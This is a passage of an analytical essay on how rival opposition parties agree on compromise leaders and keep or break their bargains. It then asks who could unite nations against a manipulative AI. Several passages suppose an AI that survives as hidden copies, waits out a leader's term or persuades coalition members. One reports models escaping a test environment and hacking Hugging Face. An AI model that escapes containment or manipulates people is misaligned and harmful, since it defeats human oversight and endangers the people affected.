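The idea that rivals prefer a leader who will soon be gone explains these choices better. Mahathir was 92 and had a named successor. Kibaki and Aylwin were both 71; Kibaki had offered to serve one term, and Aylwin served for four years. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that Frei, whom Aylwin had beaten for the nomination in 1989, easily won the coalition's next primary at 50. Frei was young enough to wait, though there is no direct evidence that Aylwin's age mattered to him or to anyone else who stood aside. Aquino was 52, five years younger than Laurel, so age can't explain her selection. The hints about a transitional presidency were also meant to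 ease the worry that a leader would stay too long.

Someone who promises to leave early can change their mind, and Kibaki did run again in 2007. Choosing an old leader eases this commitment problem a little, because age limits their time in office without anyone having to enforce it. But an old leader may also die or fall ill before the work is done.

All four leaders were well known, which fits the idea of a focal point, but so were most of the people they beat. Lagos had his television appearance, Odinga had led the revolt against Moi, and Anwar had been the most prominent figure in the Malaysian opposition for nearly twenty years. Being well known seems to have made someone a contender, but not to have decided who was chosen. Kenya's opposition rejected the proposal for a neutral figure from civil society, and the suggestion of Zaldívar as a consensus candidate failed in Chile.

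### Paying for support

Arriola attributes Kibaki's success to money. The opposition had the same rivals and ethnic divisions as before, and Kibaki had neither the reputation nor the party organisation to win votes across the country. But he had advisers who were prominent businessmen or had run state companies. They raised funds from Kenyan businesses and used the money to secure public endorsements from politicians of the main ethnic groups, starting with local notables and working up to national figures. Those politicians then asked their own communities to vote for Kibaki.

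Cash paid before the election avoids the commitment problem. The need for that cash also explains why such coalitions are common in some African countries and rare in others. Where the state controls credit, business owners who finance the opposition risk losing their loans. Arriola argues that oppositions are more likely to build coalitions this way where financial reforms have loosened that control.

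His account of the Kenyan payments rests on his 2008 interviews in Nairobi. Nyarangi's version does not mention money and gives more weight to the revolt in Moi's party and the meetings at Awori's house. The two accounts are compatible, because money could have brought in local figures while Odinga bargained over power. But money did not win over Nyachae, and it is hard to say whether the payments would have been enough if Moi had chosen a successor his colleagues liked.

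In the Philippines, donors influenced the outcome by threatening to withhold money. The accounts of Chile and Malaysia describe nothing similar, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, since people who sell endorsements seldom disclose it. The Kenyan case is worrying for a coalition against an AI because whoever pays for endorsements may be able to choose the leader without the supporters at the rally knowing.

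### What the four explanations leave out

Bargaining strength explains some of these choices more simply. The Christian Democrats were Chile's largest party, so Aylwin, their candidate, started ahead. Kibaki had come second in 1997 and already had an alliance behind him. Aquino had the sympathy of most anti-Marcos voters, according to Elvin Ong's Fulcrum article *Is an Opposition Alliance Still Possible in the 2022 Philippine Presidential Elections?* (2022). None of the three was a compromise figure in the strict sense, because each was the first choice of a large group and the other groups came to accept them. Mahathir fits the term much better, because his party was small and his partners included many of his former victims.

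Ong argues that opposition leaders make major sacrifices, such as standing aside for a rival, when several blows in quick succession have brought a regime close to falling. In his article on the Philippines, he adds that Aquino and Laurel each realised they could not win without the other, because Aquino was popular but inexperienced, while Laurel had a strong party machine but few people trusted him. The South Korean regime also looked weak two years later, but Ong finds that the two Kims had little evidence that they needed each other, and both ran.

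These three cases were also chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often compromise figures win. In Malaysia alone, the opposition lost two elections despite having a unifying figure. In 1990, Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah, another former UMNO leader with long experience of government, linked two opposition alliances whose main parties could not work together directly. *Opposition in transition* describes him much as it describes Mahathir, as someone who could bridge divisions and win voters' trust. His side won 49 of 180 seats, and the alliances later collapsed. In 2013, with Anwar as its unifying figure, the opposition won almost 51 per cent of the vote but only 89 of 222 seats, because the electoral map favoured the government.

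Arriola counts 32 opposition coalitions behind a single candidate in 85 contested African elections between 1990 and 2005. Fewer than half of these coalitions, 15, coincided with a change of power. The figures do not show how many were led by a compromise figure.

### What made a leader acceptable

With those limits in mind, the cases give some support to four qualities:

- **A name people already know.** Each leader was a national figure before the final bargaining began. Nobody in these cases united an opposition from obscurity.
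- **Something the partners lack.** Mahathir could reach Malay voters whom his partners struggled to win, and Aquino had the popular sympathy that Laurel's machine could not supply. Rivals had a selfish reason to want them.
- **An expected end.** A named successor, a promised single term or simple old age let ambitious rivals treat standing aside as a delay. Mahathir's case supports this best, and Aylwin's only by inference.
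- **An answer to the most suspicious partner.** Aylwin's coalition had agreed to pursue justice for the dictatorship's victims, and Mahathir's named the man he had jailed as the next prime minister. Both answers addressed the specific thing that the partner held against the leader.

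## Why do some shared leaders lose or break their bargains?

Rivals can agree on a leader who then loses, or who wins and breaks the promises that brought them together. The evidence on both failures comes from elections and their aftermath. For the most recent elections, it comes more from news reports and commentary than from systematic studies.

### Turkey, 2023

Six Turkish opposition parties, known as the Table of Six, planned to replace President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and restore a parliamentary system. For months they avoided discussing a candidate, to shield that person from attacks. When they did discuss one, in March 2023, the alliance almost fell apart, according to Daktilo1984 (2023), a Turkish political site. Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Kilicdaroglu faces the heat after election loss to Erdogan* (2023) reports that Meral Akşener, leader of the nationalist Good Party, had promoted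 Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. Ankara's mayor, Mansur Yavaş, was another possibility. After three days the parties settled on Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who led the Republican People's Party, and added both mayors as vice-presidential candidates. In the Taipei Times that month, the political scientist Jan-Werner Müller described the rivals they passed over as younger and more charismatic.

Erdoğan led Kılıçdaroğlu by 49.5 per cent to 44.9 in the first round, according to the London Review of Books' *Too Important*. He won the run-off with 52 per cent.

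One of the mayors might have won. A candidate who drew just over two more voters in every hundred away from Erdoğan would have beaten him in the run-off. An article on a London School of Economics blog (2023) argues that both mayors had better chances than Kılıçdaroğlu. Sinan Oğan, a nationalist who took about 5 per cent in the first round, had urged the alliance to nominate Yavaş, according to The Nation's *Turkish Election Aftershock*.

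The survey evidence is more mixed. *Difficult choices*, a study of the nomination, found that Good Party voters were uneasy about Kılıçdaroğlu and liked the mayors better. But typical voters of the main pro-Kurdish party, whose support the opposition also needed, preferred Kılıçdaroğlu. A different candidate might have gained votes in one camp and lost them in the other. Somer and McCoy (2023), in *7 Lessons from Turkey's Effort to Beat a Populist Autocrat*, note that pre-election polls gave Kılıçdaroğlu a slight edge. He lost, so a mayor's lead in similar polls might have disappeared too.

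Other explanations have little to do with the candidate. The Baker Institute's *Turkey's Opposition Must Change* points to jailed politicians, state money spent on Erdoğan's campaign and his near-monopoly of national television. It also mentions İmamoğlu's criminal conviction for insulting a public official, which stood in his way. The Moshe Dayan Center thinks voters feared that such a mixed alliance would be unstable. In *How Erdoğan's Populism Won Again*, Esen and Gumuscu (2023) blame a weak and uncoordinated campaign. Jadaliyya reports that Erdoğan's alliance also won a majority in parliament on the day of the first round, which suggests that voters' doubts were not only about Kılıçdaroğlu. The opposition may have lost a close election because of him, but nobody can show that it did.

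The blog article also suggests why the six parties might have knowingly picked a weaker candidate. They wanted a president who would give up the Turkish presidency's nearly unlimited powers, and they feared that a more popular one might not. If that was their reason, they made defeat more likely by trying to guard against a broken promise.

### Hungary, 2022

Six Hungarian opposition parties let the public choose their shared leader in a primary in autumn 2021. Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative mayor of a provincial town with no party of his own, came third in the first round. The mayor of Budapest, who had come second, withdrew in his favour, and Márki-Zay won the run-off. He closely fits the definition of a compromise figure, since most primary voters had first wanted someone else.

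In April 2022 Hungary's united opposition got 34 per cent of the list vote, against 54 per cent for Viktor Orbán's party. The same six parties had won a combined 46 per cent or so in 2018. Uniting lost them votes, or at least failed to keep the ones they had. One of the six, Jobbik, came from the far right, and many of its supporters seem to have refused to follow it into an alliance with the left.

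Müller argues that united oppositions tend to pick candidates who resemble the ruler, which can make them look merely reactive or suggest that the ruler's politics have become normal. That may have hurt Márki-Zay, but resemblance didn't stop Péter Magyar, a former insider of Orbán's party, from beating Orbán in 2026. Two other explanations for Márki-Zay's loss have at least as much support. Orbán's side dominated the media, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine weeks before the vote let Orbán present the opposition as likely to drag Hungary into the war. The opposition primary is the closest there is to a test of whether another candidate would have done better, but most of its voters were committed opponents of Orbán. Márki-Zay lost the election by 20 points, so it is hard to believe that any of the other contenders would have won.

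### Two bargains that broke after victory

Kibaki and Odinga won Kenya's 2002 election after their two camps signed a memorandum of understanding that October. Odinga's side said it promised them half the cabinet and, once Kenya had a new constitution, the post of prime minister for Odinga. But Kibaki gave his own camp more of the ministries, and his allies treated the memorandum as not legally binding.

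The rest of the promise depended on the constitution. In 2004 a national conference approved a draft with a powerful prime minister. The government rewrote it to leave most power with the president and put its version to a referendum in November 2005. Odinga campaigned against it while still a minister, and about 58 per cent of voters rejected it. Kibaki dismissed his whole cabinet and formed a new one without Odinga's group. The two men ran against each other in the 2007 election, which ended in mass violence.

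In Malaysia, Anwar received a royal pardon within a week of the 2018 victory and was soon back in parliament. The pact had set no date for the handover. Mahathir sometimes said it would happen after about two years, and on 21 February 2020 the coalition's leaders left the timing to him. Within days, most of Mahathir's party and a faction of Anwar's were negotiating with UMNO, the party they had defeated together. Mahathir resigned on 24 February, his party left the coalition, and the government fell. Muhyiddin Yassin, from Mahathir's party, became prime minister with UMNO's support.

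Malaysians still argue over whether Mahathir meant to hand over power to Anwar. He refused to join the new government, and some of the defectors seem to have acted because they thought Anwar would soon take over. The coalition had also been losing Malay voters, so it might have split even with a firm handover date. By then Najib was on trial, and UMNO had become a possible partner for people who had campaigned to remove it from power.

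### Before and after the vote

An example with invented numbers shows why victory weakens the promises in a deal like Gandhi's. Party A's leader runs and party B stands aside. Governing is worth 10 points, and A promises B four of them. Together they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. If A breaks the deal before the vote, B runs its own candidate and A's chance falls to 20 per cent. If A breaks it afterwards, B can only make life harder for A, and A loses *c* points.

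| | A keeps the promise | A breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the vote** | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| **After winning** | 6 | 10 − *c* |

The commitment problem is that before the vote, A does better by keeping its word, but once B has delivered its votes, A keeps the promise only if *c* is above four.

B may foresee this and still agree. If B had a 10 per cent chance of winning alone, running would be worth one point to it. Standing aside would be worth 2.4 points if A were certain to keep the promise, so B should accept if it thinks A is more than about 42 per cent likely to keep it. Backing Kibaki could likewise have been a reasonable choice for Odinga, even if he knew that Kibaki might break his promise.

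The example also helps explain the Turkish parties' fear. Suppose a popular candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning but only a 30 per cent chance of keeping the promise. He is worth 0.72 points to B. A less popular candidate with a 50 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise is worth 1.6 points. B will prefer the less popular candidate, even though the coalition is then more likely to lose.

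### Kenya's opposition in 2026

Kenya's opposition is now trying to unite against President William Ruto for the election due on 10 August 2027. Ruto beat Odinga by 50.49 per cent to 48.85 in 2022. In December 2025 Kalonzo Musyoka, one of the men who had wanted the nomination in 2002, said the public would know the joint candidate's name by the end of March 2026 (*Opposition to pick 2027 presidential flagbearer by March 2026, says Kalonzo*, The Standard, 2025). That deadline passed, and in July 2026 Martha Karua, another contender, said there was still no agreed formula for choosing the candidate (Maina, *United opposition and the presidential system*, 2026).

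On 24 August the leaders signed a personal pledge and a coalition agreement. KDRTV's *United Opposition Principals Sign Pact Ahead of 2027 General Election* quotes their promise to take part in "a credible process" and then campaign for whoever it selects. They had not specified the process, so any loser could later say it was not credible. Rigathi Gachagua, Ruto's former deputy, sent a representative instead of attending. Capital FM's *Linda Mwananchi endorses Sifuna in notable absence of Kalonzo, Gachagua camp* reports that he said the same day that he was a king and not a kingmaker.

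The leaders disagree about how to choose a shared leader. In *Kituyi*, Murunga (2026) describes one camp that wants each leader to mobilise a home region first and then bargain, and another that wants to agree on policies before choosing anyone. Fred Matiang'i, a former interior minister, wants a method that can be explained to the public. Mukhisa Kituyi, the opposition's official spokesman, said the secretariat he was supposed to head did not exist. Murunga sensibly argues that a rule agreed in advance gives the loser a reason to accept defeat, while one negotiated after a favourite has emerged looks rigged.

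They also disagree about when to choose. Musyoka's side wanted a decision by December, to leave time for raising money and campaigning. Gachagua's side feared that Ruto would use the extra months to win over the losing contenders, according to UA.News' *Kenya's opposition split over timing of presidential candidate nomination*. Gachagua prefers March or April 2027, and the Kenyan Daily Post's *GACHAGUA reveals date United Opposition principals will pick presidential candidate* (2026) reports that he cites Kibaki's endorsement only ten weeks before the 2002 vote. But by then Kibaki already led an alliance that had chosen him, while today's contenders are collecting separate nominations from their own parties. About nine leaders had one by late November, according to Radio Generation's *Wamalwa warns opposition infighting could cost it the 2027 race against Ruto* (2026), and Matiang'i's party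 formally nominated him on 3 December. In early December 2026 the opposition still had not agreed on how to choose a candidate.

A split in the opposition would be less disastrous than in 1992. The constitution now requires a winner to get more than half the vote and at least a quarter in 24 of the 47 counties. Otherwise, the top two candidates go to a run-off. The opposition might unite between rounds, provided Ruto doesn't win outright in the first.

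### Do any remedies work?

Written terms alone have a poor record. In Liberia, four opposition leaders signed an agreement in 2019 to run a single ticket. Their alliance broke up in early 2022 over who would lead it and whether someone had altered the text, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on the alleged alteration (Dodoo, 2026, *Liberia*). Joseph Boakai, one of the signatories, won the presidency with a running mate from outside the pact, while Alexander Cummings, another signatory, got 1.61 per cent of the vote.

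Publishing the text of a bargain would at least settle what the terms are. The Gambian coalition that removed the long-ruling Yahya Jammeh in 2016 made its terms public, and its would-be candidates openly promised to respect them, according to allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026). Its winner, Adama Barrow, had agreed to serve for three years, but he stayed for the full five and founded his own party. Voters knew he had broken his promise and still re-elected him in 2021, so *c* turned out to be small for Barrow.

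Sharing offices in advance helps only if the winner can't take them back. A Turkish president appoints and dismisses vice-presidents, so the mayors would have depended on Kılıçdaroğlu's goodwill. Aquino abolished Laurel's post. Even an elected office may not be safe, since Gachagua won his on a joint ticket with Ruto and lost it when parliament impeached him in October 2024. Seats in parliament are harder to take back. Kılıçdaroğlu's party gave its smaller allies places on its own lists, and they won more than 30 seats, which they kept after he lost. If B in the example received two of its four points in this form, A would gain only two by cheating, so a much smaller *c* would be enough to deter it.

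Fixed terms have worked where the law set them. Aylwin left after four years because the constitution set a four-year term and barred an immediate second one. Kibaki's promise to serve a single term and Barrow's to serve three years had no such legal backing. Nigeria's opposition had discussed a "Single-Term Transition Charter" for the January 2027 election, but when seven parties and factions signed a unity pact around the start of December, they didn't explain what had happened to the charter, according to HeadTopics' *Nigeria Opposition Signs Unity Pact Ahead of 2027 Vote Amid INEC Scrutiny*.

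Outside guarantors can make a bargain hold, as they did in Kenya in 2008. After the violence had killed more than 1,000 people, Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, mediated a deal between Kibaki and Odinga with strong foreign backing. Parliament wrote it into the constitution, and Odinga served as prime minister until 2013. He got the office more than five years late, and only when the country was close to civil war. Guarantors also choose what to enforce. West African governments sent troops in January 2017 to make Jammeh accept defeat, but they didn't hold Barrow to his promise to serve only three years.

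### An opponent that might come back

People might never be sure they had defeated an AI. Copies could survive on servers nobody had found, or the coalition might have contained the system without destroying it. This uncertainty could make promises easier to keep. Suppose losing B would raise the chance of the AI's return by *d*, and A would lose everything if the AI returned. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 × (1 − *d*) to A, so A keeps its word if *d* is above 0.4.

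Chile offers some support for this. Pinochet lost the presidency but commanded the army until 1998, and Aylwin's coalition stayed together and governed for 20 years. Lagos, who had stood aside in 1989, became president in 2000. An electoral system that favoured large alliances also helped, so fear of Pinochet doesn't fully explain the coalition's survival.

The threat holds allies together only while they believe in it. If the AI went quiet, they might think they had won, and A would start to treat *d* as zero.

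Allies who still believe in the threat face a different problem, because a leader with emergency powers has a reason to say that the emergency continues. Her promise to step down when the danger passes means little if she decides when that is. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government declared a state of emergency and renewed it seven times, for two years in all. While it was in force, voters narrowly approved the powerful presidency that the Table of Six later wanted to undo. Malaysia's 2021 emergency, which Muhyiddin requested over Covid-19 while his majority was in doubt, suspended parliament, but it had an end date of 1 August and the government let it lapse.

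A coalition could make a leader's powers expire on a set date unless the members vote to renew them. Nobody would then have to prove that the AI was gone before the leader gave up her powers. But the AI would know the date too, and could wait for it or try to persuade enough members to vote against renewal.

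## Who or what could unite people across nations?

Parties within one country can choose a leader from among politicians their voters already know. Countries facing a manipulative AI would have fewer people to choose from, and a good candidate would have to pass four tests:

- **Acceptance:** rival states, above all the United States and China, can tolerate the person.
- **Trust:** ordinary people in many countries believe what the person tells them.
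- **Independence:** the person doesn't depend on AI companies for money or position.
- **Execution:** somebody carries out what the person decides.

The evidence comes from a large survey, military and diplomatic history, and news reports up to early December 2026. None of it concerns a coalition against an AI, so the conclusions below are matters of judgement.

### Heads of government and the Secretary-General

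Presidents and prime ministers are best able to put decisions into effect, because they can compel companies to act in ways that scientists and clerics cannot. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and its rival OpenAI had to delay and restrict another because of officials' concerns, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

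National leaders do worst on acceptance by other countries. If an American president led the coalition, China's government would have to take direction from its main rival, and Washington would find it just as hard to follow a Chinese leader. Foreign publics might object too, much as Malaysian voters became less supportive of the opposition when they expected its least-liked party to govern. The prime minister of a small country would alarm fewer people but couldn't get a data centre in Virginia switched off. The large powers' leaders also have a stake in keeping their own countries' AI companies ahead.

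The UN Secretary-General represents 193 member states and has no obvious tie to AI companies, but commands no army and depends on governments for money. Rival powers tolerate Secretaries-General partly because they can ignore them. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press report, mentions growing doubts about the UN's relevance and American funding cuts.

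### Do people want scientists to lead?

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, are the best-known scientists warning about it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel has drawn members from about 30 countries, including China.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) is the largest recent study of trust in scientists. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023, in countries that hold 79 per cent of the world's population. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. The table combines figures from the study and the team's own summary, *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (Marques, Mede and colleagues, 2025).

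| View of scientists | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| They should communicate with the public | 83% |
| They are qualified | 78% |
| Most are honest | 57% |
| Most care about people's well-being | 56% |
| They should be more involved in policymaking | 52% |
| They should advocate specific policies | 49% |
| They pay attention to others' views | 42% |

Many more people think scientists know their subject than want them to push for policies. The survey didn't ask whether people would accept a scientist as a leader, which goes further than advocacy. A patient may believe a doctor's diagnosis and still want to choose the treatment. Similarly, competence can support a leader's legitimacy through good results, but it doesn't mean people have agreed to be led.

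Trust was relatively low, however, in Russia and several other former Soviet republics. Conservatives in several Western countries trusted scientists less than liberals did, though most countries showed no clear link between trust and politics. The questionnaire may not have measured the same thing in every language, so small gaps between countries mean little. Moderate average trust also doesn't mean that most people have high trust in scientists. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites a 2018 figure showing that only 18 per cent of the world's people did, and notes that trust fell in France, Italy and the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic.

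All these figures concern scientists in general. Bengio or Hinton might do better or worse, especially once people saw them as politicians.

### Religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had written about workers in the industrial revolution. He said AI raised similar questions about labour and human dignity. He leads about 1.4 billion Catholics and doesn't owe his position to any AI company. But Catholics are a small minority in China, India and most of the Middle East, and the Vatican has diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than Beijing.

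Pope John Paul II helped Argentina and Chile settle a dispute over islands in the Beagle Channel. The two countries came close to war in 1978, then accepted him as mediator. Argentina's military rulers never accepted the settlement he proposed in 1980. The countries signed a treaty in 1984, after an elected Argentine government had put the terms to a referendum. Even in two largely Catholic countries, the pope could only propose terms, and a coalition including China would not be largely Catholic.

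Religious leaders might do more by vouching for other people's warnings. Cologna and colleagues found that religious people trusted scientists slightly more than others did, and the link was clearer in Muslim countries such as Turkey, Bangladesh and Malaysia. Clerics who repeated a scientist's warning would therefore not necessarily have to overcome their followers' distrust of science.

### Insiders who warn about their own industry

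Executives and researchers at AI companies resemble the former regime figures who led some opposition movements. They know how the systems work, and they attract attention when they criticise what they helped build. But many of them own shares in these companies or draw salaries from them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a financial interest can weaken an insider's warning. Suppose people put the chance that an AI is dangerous at 20 per cent. A neutral insider would raise the alarm 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. On hearing the alarm, people should raise their estimate to 60 per cent. If the insider knew just as much but had a profit motive that increased the false alarm rate from 10 to 40 per cent, the same warning should raise their estimate only to about 27 per cent.

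Critics made this kind of objection in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter seeking ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who said the bosses who signed "could just stop". Others suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. That may well be true, but a stranger in another country can't check it.

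Sinofsky underrates competition in his objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which the two groups in Levine and colleagues' work ended up fighting. A chief executive who pauses one company's work could lose ground to the others.

A serving chief executive hasn't broken with the industry as Mahathir broke with UMNO, so the closer parallel is someone who has left it, preferably at some personal sacrifice. Insiders also disagree about the remedy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three proposals made within two weeks of one another that July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body to test models under federal oversight, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, wanted more open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic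 wanted mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips. Beijing resents chip controls, so Amodei's proposal would make it hard for him to win support there.

| Candidate | Acceptance | Trust | Independence | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Poor among rivals | Mainly at home | Doubtful | Strong at home |
| Secretary-General | Fair, once chosen | Uncertain | Good | Weak |
| Scientist | Fair | Good on knowledge | Varies | None without governments |
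| Pope | Mixed | Mainly among followers | Good | Weak |
| AI company insider | Poor | Disputed | Poor, better after leaving | Only in one company |

No type passes all four tests. Acceptance and execution conflict, because governments have reason to fear an outside leader who can get things done in their countries.

### Why the Allies accepted Eisenhower

The United States and Britain got around that conflict in the Second World War. In December 1943, Franklin Roosevelt chose Dwight Eisenhower to command the invasion of north-west Europe. Winston Churchill had earlier promised the job to Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, but conceded that it should go to an American, since the United States would supply most of the troops. Most people expected Roosevelt to name George Marshall, his army chief of staff, but Roosevelt decided he couldn't spare him from Washington. Eisenhower was therefore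 something of a compromise, though both governments had already watched him command their combined forces in the Mediterranean.

Britain gave up less control than it might have by accepting Eisenhower as commander. He answered to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of American and British military chiefs. His deputy was British, as were the commanders of the land, sea and air forces for the Normandy landings. Partners could also refuse him. In January 1945 he planned to withdraw from Strasbourg, but he changed his plan after Charles de Gaulle insisted on defending the city.

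The arrangement suggests that rivals for influence will accept one person's orders if the task is narrow and their own officers hold the posts around him. But Britain and the United States were already fighting the same war and had built the joint committee before they chose Eisenhower. The Soviet Union, whose aims differed far more from theirs, coordinated some of its plans with the Western Allies but never put its armies under him. Relations between the United States and China today look more like those between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union than those between the United States and Britain.

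### Ten ballots for a Secretary-General

The UN uses vetoes to find a secretary-general whom hostile powers can tolerate. The Security Council recommends one candidate, and the General Assembly then appoints that person. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). Before the formal vote, members hold secret polls, marking each name "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion". In later polls the five permanent members use red ballots, so the results show how many of them object, but not which ones.

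António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Council began polling on 30 July, and in October none of the seven candidates had all five permanent members' support, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). These were the leaked results for the top four in the tenth poll, on 30 November:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
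|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Business Standard gives Rodrigues-Birkett five negative votes, while Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026) has seven.

Grynspan had enough votes to win, but at least two of the Council's five permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh's government nominated her only on 21 October. In ten days she had reduced the number of permanent members opposing her from three to one, but she was still one vote short of the nine she needed. Human rights groups object to both women. They object to Nusseibeh because her country has been accused of supporting a Sudanese paramilitary force, which it denies. By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate, and the American ambassador had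 raised the possibility of appointing a caretaker.

Giving each of the five powers a veto makes it hard to find an acceptable candidate. If each power has an 80 per cent chance of tolerating a given candidate, and they judge independently, all five will tolerate that candidate about 33 per cent of the time. With eight such candidates, the chance that all five will tolerate at least one is 96 per cent. If each power's chance of tolerating a candidate is only 50 per cent, that figure drops to 22 per cent. Real powers don't judge independently, since a candidate who pleases Washington may displease Moscow for that very reason. Adding more names therefore helps less than it would if they did.

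Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador, one of the candidates, made the promise that had helped Kibaki, offering to serve one five-year term instead of the customary two. She reportedly finished last in the tenth poll. A short term may reassure rivals about a strong contender, but it didn't make a weak candidate like A-Baki a compromise figure.

Past deadlocks over the Secretary-General have ended in several ways. According to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, the Council also needed ten rounds in 1996 before it settled on Kofi Annan. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash, the Soviet Union wanted three people to share the job. As a compromise, U Thant of Burma became acting Secretary-General for the rest of the term, and he later got the post in full. In 1950 the General Assembly got around a Soviet veto by extending Trygve Lie's term, but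 this didn't make him acceptable to Moscow, which refused to deal with him. He announced his resignation two years later.

A coalition against an AI could rarely spend four months on polls. And if even one of the five governments were compromised, the AI could block every capable candidate.

### Can people unite behind a text?

If no person is acceptable, people might converge on a statement. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, which is close to what a focal point does. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed it.

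The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was more demanding. Its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than people until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, among the signers. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, mentions policymakers and faith leaders. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and celebrated that Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, had signed the same letter.

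Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, an online forum post, complains that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said they wanted to go slower or have more time, but kept insisting that coordination could never happen.

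The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they don't seek a slowdown now. Amodei signed this time, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August, according to a statement of support from US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

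Support was uneven, though. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces an early tally in which signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI workforce, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed.

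Amodei's record suggests that a statement's demand matters more than its subject. He signed the 2023 sentence, which committed him to nothing in particular, and the request for tools, but not the call for a ban. The July letter also gained support by being vague. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks AI is likely to destroy civilisation, argues that its phrase "address emerging risks" lets readers think of recent hacking incidents while some signers mean human extinction. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

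Such a text resembles a compromise figure. But people who agree on its words can still disagree about what they require, as with the Kenyan opposition's pledge to respect "a credible process". Signatures also don't bind anyone who didn't sign. More than 33,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies didn't pause.

The July letter has a problem abroad because its leading signers work for American companies and appealed to Washington for help. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

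### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have taken some steps towards cooperating on AI. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides' accounts were similar, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's foreign ministry wrote "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

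On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't mention whether the incident channel was working. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, says that Trump urged caution about AI's dangers the same day but said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow measures meant to control or stifle the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic limits, but BigGo is a financial news aggregator and the claim needs better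 confirmation.

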